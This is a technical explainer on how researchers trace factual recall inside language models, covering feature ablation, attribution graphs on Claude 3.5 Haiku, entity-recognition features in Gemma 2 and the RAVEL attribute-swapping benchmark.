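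If crowding has the same effect in Sonnet, the bridge feature should be messy to steer, since it has many close neighbours. This is a guess, for two reasons. The formula holds only for small pushes, and ten times the maximum is a large push. The study also excluded features that were almost never active on the last tokens of 2,048 texts, which would rule out most features for individual landmarks.

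### How researchers use feature steering now

Neuronpedia's *Steering* page lets anyone turn up features in several open-weight models and compare the replies with the normal model's. Neuronpedia describes the tool as similar to Golden Gate Claude. By default, the tool adds the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature. Adding the direction is simpler because the software doesn't need the rest of the dictionary.

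Feature steering has a more modest reputation as a way to control a model than it had in May 2024. Anthropic concluded that it might not yet be reliable for targeted changes, and prompting has continued to outperform it even in tests designed to give the features a better chance. Steering can still work well for particular uses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that their personality features steered a model more stably than a direction computed from the difference between average activations.

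The technique has worked better as an experiment on the features themselves, its original purpose. Templeton and colleagues had not set out to beat other steering methods, and expected that simpler directions might steer the model as well or better given enough examples. They thought the main advantage of a dictionary was that it could uncover concepts nobody had thought to look for.

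## Which features change the answer to a factual question

At the end of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", many of a model's features are active, and most may have little to do with the answer. Templeton and colleagues found that the most active features on a prompt often respond to punctuation, grammar or particular words.

Steering shows what a feature does when it is much stronger than usual. To find out whether a model uses a feature to answer an ordinary question, researchers turn the feature off and see how the output changes.

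### Ablation and attribution

Ablation clamps a feature to zero and leaves the other features and the reconstruction error alone. For a factual question, researchers usually measure the difference between the logit of the right answer and the logit of a wrong answer called the baseline. If the right answer, France, leads Italy by 3 logits, the model gives France about 20 times Italy's probability, since $e^3 \approx 20$. If ablating a feature cuts the lead to 1 logit, the ratio falls to about 2.7, and the feature's ablation effect is 2 logits.

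This takes one run of the model for every active feature at every token. A prompt of 20 tokens with 300 active features on each would need 6,000 runs. Attribution estimates all of these effects at once from a single gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_j = f_j(x)\,\big(d_j \cdot \nabla_x (L_{\text{answer}} - L_{\text{baseline}})\big)$$

Here $L$ is a logit, $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ is its direction. The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with small changes in the activation $x$, and its dot product with $d_j$ is the rate along the feature's direction. Multiplying this rate by $f_j(x)$ gives the attribution, which estimates how much the logit difference would fall if the feature were ablated by setting its activation to zero. A positive attribution means that the feature supports the answer.

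Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, the answer is France, the baseline is Italy and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1).

| Feature | Activation | Direction | Direction · gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 4 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The word "tower" | 10 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.22 | −1.1 |

The feature for the word "tower" is the most active, but the Eiffel Tower feature has twice as much attribution because the logit difference between France and Italy is more sensitive to the Eiffel Tower feature's direction. The Pisa feature shifts the logit difference toward Italy, so ablating it should increase the difference in favor of France by about 1.1 logits.

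Attribution assumes that the later layers respond linearly as a feature's activation falls to zero, but they often don't. Suppose they add half a logit to France's lead for each unit of the Eiffel Tower direction up to 3 units, and nothing beyond that. At 4 units the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, but ablating the feature would reduce France's lead by 1.5 logits.

Ablation catches this case but can miss redundant features. If either of two features is enough to produce the answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still produces it. Only ablating both together would show that the model relies on them.

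### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues tested Sonnet on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which requires several facts to complete. A person would connect Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, the team with California, and California with Sacramento. The researchers compared the logit of "Sacramento" with that of "Albany", the capital of New York State and Sonnet's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. They ablated every active feature in the smallest dictionary.

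The five features with the largest ablation effects were, in order, those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order.

These features would have been hard to find by looking at activations. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

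Ablation effect had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation across all the features active on this prompt and one other. In the other prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and Sonnet chooses between "sad" and "happy" to describe how he feels. The features with the largest effects responded to a need for solitude and to sadness. The most active features, excluding those that fire on the marker at the start of the text, included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

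The capitals feature must favour Sacramento over Albany in this prompt, because a feature that made every state capital equally likely would have no effect on the difference between them. A plausible explanation is that later layers combine it with the California feature, which alone would promote Los Angeles or San Francisco just as readily as Sacramento.

The Kobe Bryant feature still has a large effect at a layer where the California feature is already active. Ablating a feature doesn't change any other feature at the same layer, so the Bryant feature's effect must come from how later layers use it, not from the California feature at that layer. Sonnet may therefore have only partly inferred the state by the middle of the model. Templeton and colleagues similarly concluded that Sonnet had partly inferred John's mood while still processing what he had said.

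The experiment can't show that the Bryant feature produced the Lakers feature, which then produced the California feature. The list contains the steps a person would expect, but any links between them would have to be in earlier layers, which the dictionary doesn't cover. Later researchers looked for such links with attribution graphs, which connect features across layers.

### A different question about the same player

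These five features might be the ones Sonnet associates with Bryant regardless of the question. To check this, Templeton and colleagues used a second prompt: "The biggest rival of the team for which Kobe Bryant played basketball is the". The expected answer is "Boston" (the Boston Celtics).

| Feature | Effect on "Sacramento" | Effect on "Boston" |
|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | Among the top five | Among the top two |
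| Los Angeles Lakers | Among the top five | Among the top two |
| California | Among the top five | Low |
| Los Angeles | Among the top five | Low |
| Rivalries, enemies and competitors | Not among the top five | Next after the top two |

The features for Bryant and his team have large effects on the answers to both questions, while those for his state and city have large effects only on the answer about a state capital. Which features have large effects therefore depends on the relation being asked about as well as the entity. One would expect this if Sonnet can use the same entity feature to recall many different facts, and the wording of the question determines which attribute it uses.

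The low effects of the California and Los Angeles features have two possible explanations. Sonnet may retrieve many of Bryant's attributes as soon as it processes his name, with later layers using only the relevant ones. The California feature would then be active on the rival prompt, but the answer "Boston" would not depend on it. Alternatively, Sonnet may retrieve the state only when the question requires it, so the feature would be inactive and ablating it would do nothing. The ablation effects are the same in both cases, but comparing the feature's activations on the two prompts would help to distinguish them. However, the California feature could also be active just because Sonnet is processing the word "Lakers" or "Los Angeles", without fully retrieving the state.

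The control also tests only whether features affect the answer, not whether they determine it. If the California feature carries the information about the state, replacing it with a Texas feature should change the answer from Sacramento to Austin. Ablation only removes information, so it can't test this prediction.

### How representative the example is

The group described the prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mainly represented the input words or the coming output, with no informative steps in between. They suspected that most of the relevant computation there happened before or after the middle layer. Their preliminary results suggested that dictionaries for other layers could reveal some of the missing steps.

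The results also depended on the baseline token. With some baselines, the method picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. Templeton and colleagues suggested that these features steer Sonnet towards naming a city rather than continuing with an uninformative phrase such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball". Comparing Sacramento with Albany doesn't show this effect, because both continuations name a city. A feature's effect is therefore always relative to a pair of continuations, and which features count as answering the question depends on the pair.

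The correlations of 0.81 and 0.12 come from only two prompts, one of which does not involve facts about entities. They are good evidence that activation can be a poor guide to a feature's effect, but not that it is equally poor for most questions.

### Discovery scores against actual effects

Several papers from 2026 used more prompts, and models that anyone can download, to test how a feature's activity differs from its effect on the answer. The broadest, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), compared discovery scores with the effects of interventions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A discovery score measures how closely a feature's activation tracks some behaviour across many prompts, such as the correlation between the activation and the probability of the right answer. The study's eleven tasks included recalling countries'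 capitals and languages and people's birthplaces and occupations.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A discovery method had selected and ranked 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature changed the model's activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that a feature's rank may not match its effect, but not how often this happens.

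They also proved that discovery scores cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. In a minimal example, two quantities always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. Both predict the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect on it. Similarly, if features for the Eiffel Tower and Paris are nearly always active together, a researcher might be unable to tell from ordinary text which one the model uses to produce "France". The gradient can distinguish them because it comes from the model's own computation rather than the pattern of activations across texts.

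Guo and colleagues ablated single features and compared the effect on the answer's log-probability with two predictions. One came from the gradient, as in attribution. The other came from a linear probe, a simple model fitted to predict the output from how strongly the final token's activation points along the feature's direction.

| Model | Correct direction of change, gradient | Correct direction of change, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
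|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

These figures average over all tasks with enough data, not just the factual ones. They give context for the Sonnet correlation of 0.81 by showing that attribution nearly always predicts the direction of an effect, but how well it predicts the size varies a lot between models.

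The probe's results look worse than guessing because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a predicted change of almost zero, nearly always for this reason. This is a risk when studying facts because the entity's name usually comes several tokens before the end of the prompt. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt mostly avoided the problem, but they still overestimated the features' effects.

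Attribution was also better for choosing features. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task using one set of prompts and ablated them together on another. In every model and task, the features with the highest attributions had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation or by probe. In three of the four models, they also had a larger effect than features chosen by the discovery method from the Turkish example.

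The gradient is accurate only for moderate changes. When the researchers pushed the activation along a feature's direction by the feature's maximum activation, attribution still predicted the correct sign of the effect for at least 93% of features. At five times the maximum, the actual effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for 65% to 74% of the features that the discovery method selected.

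### Features that track truth and features that change the answer

A model can also represent a statement's truth in a way that researchers can read but that has little influence on its reply. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B with statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and other facts. The researchers told the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", and used an existing linear probe that reads truth from the model's activations.

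The features of a 16,384-feature dictionary were ranked by how closely their directions matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the features closest to the probe were not in the second list.

Ablating 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating equal-sized sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the rest, with shared features changing 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. Matching the probe therefore appears to be some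 evidence, though weak, that a feature affects the answer.

The correlation between sensitivity and average activation was only 0.07. This is less striking than the similar figure for Sonnet, because sensitivity is based on the gradient alone, while attribution multiplies the gradient by the activation. However, selecting features by both their activation and their match with the probe changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as selecting by the match alone.

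In a test on 800 statements, ablating the 16 shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. It did not make the model more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features supply evidence for answering "True". The features therefore affect how the model judges statements in general, and the experiment doesn't link them to knowledge of any particular city or inventor.

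### Comparisons with equally active features

A fair test of ablation compares the chosen features with others that are about as active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this for tasks in which a model must infer a pattern from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others with similar activation frequencies and average strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Since the two sets were similarly active, the difference must come from how later layers use them. The study selected different features for factual attributes, so the drop may be a different size for questions about entities.

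*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a small puzzle-solving network and found that ablating its most active features had no greater effect than ablating the same number of random ones. The network is not a language model, but the finding is consistent with the results on the Kobe Bryant prompt, where most of the top features by activation had little effect.

Cho and colleagues compared features for single words with random features whose average activation was within a factor of two of theirs. Ablating the word features lowered the model's logit for the word significantly more than ablating the random ones in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary family. Many of the word features still had little effect. The logit changed by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers but for only 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

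The test measures whether a feature for a word promotes that same word. A feature for "Turkey" could score low and still help the model produce "Turkish", so a low score doesn't rule out a role in retrieving facts. A high score doesn't prove such a role either, because a feature that promotes "Sacramento" may do so only after other features have determined the answer.

The effect of ablating a feature also depends heavily on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a word feature in the last quarter of the layers reduced the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as in the first quarter, depending on the dictionary family. Ablations in the first quarter disrupted the layers that followed about 7 to 16 times as much as ablations in the last quarter. An early feature for an entity's name could therefore be essential to recalling a fact but have only a small direct effect on the output. This makes rankings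 from a single layer, such as the one for Sonnet, hard to compare with rankings from another.

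## Tracing the path from an entity to its attribute

The ablations on the Kobe Bryant prompt did not show how Claude 3 Sonnet arrived at California. It might have inferred the state from the team or retrieved both directly from Bryant's name. A dictionary for a single layer can't distinguish the two, because different earlier computations can produce the same activation.

A dictionary at every layer would show which features become active first, but not which ones cause the others. Bryant's name could activate a Lakers feature in an early layer and a California feature in a later one without the first causing the second. To test whether the Lakers feature contributes to the California feature, a researcher has to follow its effect through the MLPs in between. Because MLPs are nonlinear, that effect depends on everything else in the activation.

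*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gets around this by replacing the MLPs with a simpler network made of features and tracing the links between those features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstructing an activation. Its features therefore approximate parts of the MLP's computation. One might detect the direction for Dallas in the input and add the direction for Texas to the output.

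In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i f_i^{k}\, d_i^{k \to \ell}$$

where $f_i^{k}$ is the activation of a feature that reads from layer $k$, and $d_i^{k \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

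A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations because its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer represent this as a chain of nearly identical features. In one comparison on an 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

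The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. It has about as many features as the largest Sonnet dictionary, but they cover every layer instead of one. It therefore probably has features for fewer rare entities at any given depth, which makes famous names such as Dallas and Michael Jordan the natural test cases.

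### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's predictions and call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, their best version predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time can't be used to explain a particular answer.

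They therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output and reuse the real model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way.

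With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, one feature affects another only through additions and multiplications by constants. The total input to a feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term $f_s w_{s \to t}$ is one link in the attribution graph. Like the attribution scores on the Kobe Bryant prompt, a link multiplies an activation by a rate of change, but it can end at another feature instead of an answer.

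The feature $t$ becomes active only if its total input exceeds a threshold, so it can require two kinds of input at once. Suppose $t$ promotes the word "Austin" and has a threshold of 3. If features for Texas contribute 2 and features for naming a capital contribute another 2, the total is 4 and $t$ is active. If only one group contributes, the total is 2 and $t$ stays inactive.

Besides features, the graph contains the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent the parts of the MLP outputs that the researchers had to add back. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. The researchers discard the links that contribute little to the output, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related features by hand.

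### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku assigns "Austin" a probability of 98%. It might infer the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains a path of each kind:

1. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate features related to Texas.
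2. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The researchers label this group "say a capital".
3. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", both directly and by activating a "say Austin" group.
4. The Dallas features also have a link straight to the "say Austin" group that bypasses Texas.

The boxes in this diagram are groups of features, not individual entity features. The Texas group contains several features for different subjects connected with the state, including one for its law and government. Lindsey and colleagues grouped these features because they appeared to serve the same purpose on this prompt. On another prompt, the connection with law might be what matters.

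The "say Austin" group includes a feature that is active on various landmarks in central Texas. Its label reflects its most relevant property here, which is that it strongly promotes the token "Austin" in the output. An automatic description based only on the texts that activate the feature could easily miss this effect and describe it as a landmarks feature.

### Testing the steps

The graph describes the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its main steps by intervening on Haiku itself. They finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They then inhibited one group at a time by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation.

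Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the activation of the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Haiku's leading answers for this prompt then changed to Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led Haiku to produce continuations that were not capitals.

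Some of the agreement between the graph and these tests is automatic. An intervention changes what a group writes over a range of layers. The procedure prevents indirect effects from developing within that range, so features inside it must respond as the graph's direct links predict. No such guarantee applies to the model's answer, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the answer as the most important evidence.

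A more demanding prediction is that replacing the state should replace the capital. The ablations on Sonnet could not test this. For Haiku, the researchers ran the same kind of prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from prompts about four other cities.

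| City in the second prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The Sacramento and Victoria results are especially informative because neither city is the best known in its state or province. If the new features had only made Haiku mention a city associated with the place, Los Angeles and Vancouver would have been more likely answers. Constantinople is weaker evidence, since strongly activating features for the Byzantine Empire might make Haiku name the empire's most famous city even without a question about capitals.

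Swapping in places that aren't American states took four times the strength needed for states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for a prompt about a state. Interventions this strong may also produce effects that the features don't have at their ordinary activations, as with Golden Gate Claude. The swaps are good evidence that Haiku can use a representation of the state to find the capital, but weaker evidence about how much it normally relies on one.

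They also don't measure how much the direct link from Dallas to Austin contributes. Dallas was still in the prompt during every swap, yet Austin was no longer the top answer, so the direct link couldn't outweigh a strong push towards another place. On the unmodified prompt, the two paths don't compete, because both favour Austin. Measuring the direct link's share would require blocking that link alone.

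### A fact with one step

Unlike the Dallas question, which needs an intermediate entity, a question about the Eiffel Tower's country needs only one fact. Ameisen and colleagues traced a similar case in their 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence.

Two paths lead to the answer "basketball". Features for the words "plays" and "sport" promote the names of sports in general, such as basketball and football. Features for Michael Jordan activate features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group. The relation seems to narrow the answer to a sport, and the entity to determine which sport.

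Some of the Jordan features also promote "basketball" without going through any later MLP. Attention can carry information directly from the name to the end of the prompt, so part of the path has no intermediate feature.

The Jordan group is much less specific than Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. It contains an early feature for the two tokens of the name, features that respond to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and several that respond to unrelated subjects. One of them is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. In this small model, the information that leads to the answer comes from a mix of features rather than a single feature specific to Jordan.

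Like the ablations on the two Kobe Bryant prompts, the graph for one prompt can't show whether the model retrieves the sport whenever it processes the name or only when the question requires it.

### Recognising a name

A model might recognise a name without knowing the fact a user asks for. To study the difference, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan and said it had no definite record of Batkin. When they removed the chat format and let the model continue a plain sentence about Batkin, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

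In the chat format, Haiku appears to decline to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features gets direct input from features that are active on almost any exchange between a user and the assistant. A second group adds to this input. The features in this second group respond to surnames in general, but the researchers labeled them "unknown name" because of what they do in the graph.

To answer a question, Haiku must therefore overcome the default. Michael Jordan features activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and all of these suppress the "can't answer" group, which allows Haiku to answer. A separate path from the Jordan features determines what Haiku says by promoting "Basketball".

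The interventions mostly fit this account. Haiku normally had a 99.7% probability of beginning its reply about Batkin by declining to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that activating the "known answer" features at five times the reference strength reduced this to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer, at 51%. The model had no information about Batkin's sport, so the features can't have supplied it and only removed what kept the model from guessing.

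In the Jordan prompt, activating the "can't answer" features at 20 times the reference strength raised the probability of declining to 54%, with "Basketball" at 34%. But activating the "unknown name" features at the same strength left "Basketball" at 99%, although the graph suggests it should have made the model more likely to decline. Because of this result and the very high strengths they needed, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

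### When a familiar name leads to a false answer

If recognition and retrieval are separate, recognition can succeed when retrieval fails. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though less strongly. Inhibiting these features enough made Haiku decline to name a paper.

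They also asked Haiku about Josh Batson, a member of their own group. Haiku declined to answer, and the "known answer" features were inactive. When they activated those features at five times the reference strength, Haiku described him as a researcher who had written several papers, but it still declined to name one. At 15 times, it described him as an American author and invented a work on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

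In the Karpathy answer, familiarity with his name probably suppressed the default, leaving the model to choose a plausible deep learning paper. This is one case, and the "known answer" features were only weakly active in it. But it shows why strong feature activity on an entity's name is not enough evidence that the model has retrieved a fact, since the features may indicate only that the name is familiar.

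### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Ordinary sparse autoencoders had already shown something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group.

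At the last token of each name, they measured how often every feature was active on known and on unknown entities. To find features that worked for all four types, they ranked each feature by its smallest difference between the two groups in any type. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on known entities such as "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on altered versions such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Each of these features responds to many entities without identifying any of them, so they are not entity features.

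The features came from dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2, but they also affected the chat version. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction, the model declined far less often. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

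These interventions were strong, about twice the length of the activation vector. But Ferrando and colleagues compared them with steering along random features at the same strength, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

They also traced how recognition affects retrieval in Gemma 2. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later ones move attributes from there to the end of the prompt. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name in these later layers. Recognition may therefore affect both whether the model answers and how much information about the entity reaches the position where it writes the answer.

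### What the graphs leave out

The effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found would not appear in an attribution graph. The graph can show what attention carries from one token to another, but it is computed with the attention pattern held fixed. It therefore can't explain why the end of the prompt attends to "Dallas" or how a different question would change this. Ameisen and colleagues also held attention fixed during their interventions, so those tests could not reveal changes in attention either.

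Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of this problem when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in French. An important connection between the features for opposites and those for "large" seemed to run through changes in attention, which the method could not trace.

Error nodes leave another gap in the path. The researchers can calculate how much an error node contributes to a later feature, but they can't interpret the node or trace it back to earlier features. If the transcoder has no feature for an intermediate entity, the path stops at an error node.

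The cross-layer design can also hide steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for a country. In the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer and no longer showed this interaction. If the model works as the per-layer graph suggests, the cross-layer graph misses part of how the model gets from a city to its country. The direct link from Dallas to Austin could also be a merged path, though nobody has shown that it is.

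In more general tests, the corrected copy resembled the real model over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues compared the strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change to both models, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew substantially over the following layers, so a graph is less reliable for long chains than for single links.

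Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The Dallas case shows that Haiku can reach an answer through an intermediate entity, but we can't estimate how often it does so from a selection of successful cases.

### Replication and fragility

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a problem researchers had already partly solved. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. These neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

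Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model. The graph led to relevant features, including some that were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But several promoted large numbers without properly accounting for the starting year. One could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

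The method partly succeeded. It found features related to the task, but individually they did not match the known mechanism. Goodfire suggests that measuring each feature alone may be misleading, because several features could produce the right comparison together. The test involved numbers and used features selected from a single prompt, so it provides little evidence about whether graphs for facts would match a known mechanism.

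Li found a different weakness in graphs built from sparse autoencoders on small Pythia models. Standard graphs are built on the assumption that an intervention changes how strong the active features are but not which ones are active. In five pairs of public TopK dictionaries, setting one feature to zero changed the set of active features in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. The features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the total change.

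Li therefore proposed choosing the active features again after estimating the effect of the intervention. In one pair of dictionaries, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output would change in a test of subject–verb agreement. When the dictionary converted the features that had become active or inactive back into an activation, the resulting change was larger than the one in the model.

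The size of this problem for Haiku is unknown. In a TopK dictionary, one feature becoming active can push another out. Haiku's transcoder uses JumpReLU, which avoids that competition but still lets a feature jump from zero to a substantial activation. Activations in a ReLU dictionary rise smoothly from zero, and in the one pair of these dictionaries that Li tested, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. The Dallas swaps are less vulnerable to this problem than the graph they were based on, because their effects were measured in Haiku's own answers.

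## Changing one attribute of an entity and leaving the rest

When researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They did not check whether the model still answered other questions about Dallas correctly, such as its time zone. A stricter test would also check this. If features represent an entity's attributes separately, a researcher should be able to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about the language spoken there remains French.

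*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest unchanged. Most later tests of how well sparse autoencoders separate attributes use its data.

### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention uses two prompts. The base prompt is the one the model completes, such as "Paris is in the country of". The source prompt mentions another entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher replaces part of the activation on the base prompt with its value on the source prompt, runs the later layers, and reads the model's answer.

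With a sparse autoencoder, this takes four steps:

1. Choose the features that are supposed to carry the country.
2. Encode the activation at the last token of "Paris" and at the last token of "Tokyo".
3. Copy the values of the chosen features from Tokyo to Paris, and leave the other features alone.
4. Decode the result and put it back into the base prompt.

Suppose the chosen France feature has an activation of 5 on Paris and 0 on Tokyo, and the chosen Japan feature has an activation of 0 on Paris and 4 on Tokyo. The swap sets the France feature to 0 and the Japan feature to 4. Both values occur on real text, unlike the value used to produce Golden Gate Claude, which was clamped at ten times the feature's maximum.

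### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

RAVEL scores a swap in two ways. Let $E$ be the base entity, $E'$ the source entity, and $A_E$ the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. Cause is how often the target attribute takes the source's value:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer} = A_{E'} \mid \text{question about } A)$$

Iso, short for isolation, is how often the other attributes keep the base's values. With $n$ attributes in total,

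$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{answer} = B_E \mid \text{question about } B)$$

Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso. All three run from 0 to 1.

In the example below, Paris is the base, Tokyo is the source and the country is the target.

| Question about Paris | Usual answer | Correct answer after the swap | Model's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
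| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Europe |

The country changed, so Cause is 1. Only one of the other two attributes stayed the same, so Iso is 0.5 and Disentangle is 0.75. The published scores are averages over many pairs of entities and many wordings.

### Why a feature for a whole city fails

Now suppose the chosen features are entity features for Paris and Tokyo. If the swap works, the model answers every question as if it were about Tokyo. The country changes to Japan as intended, but the language also changes to Japanese and the continent to Asia, so Cause is 1, Iso is 0 and Disentangle is 0.5.

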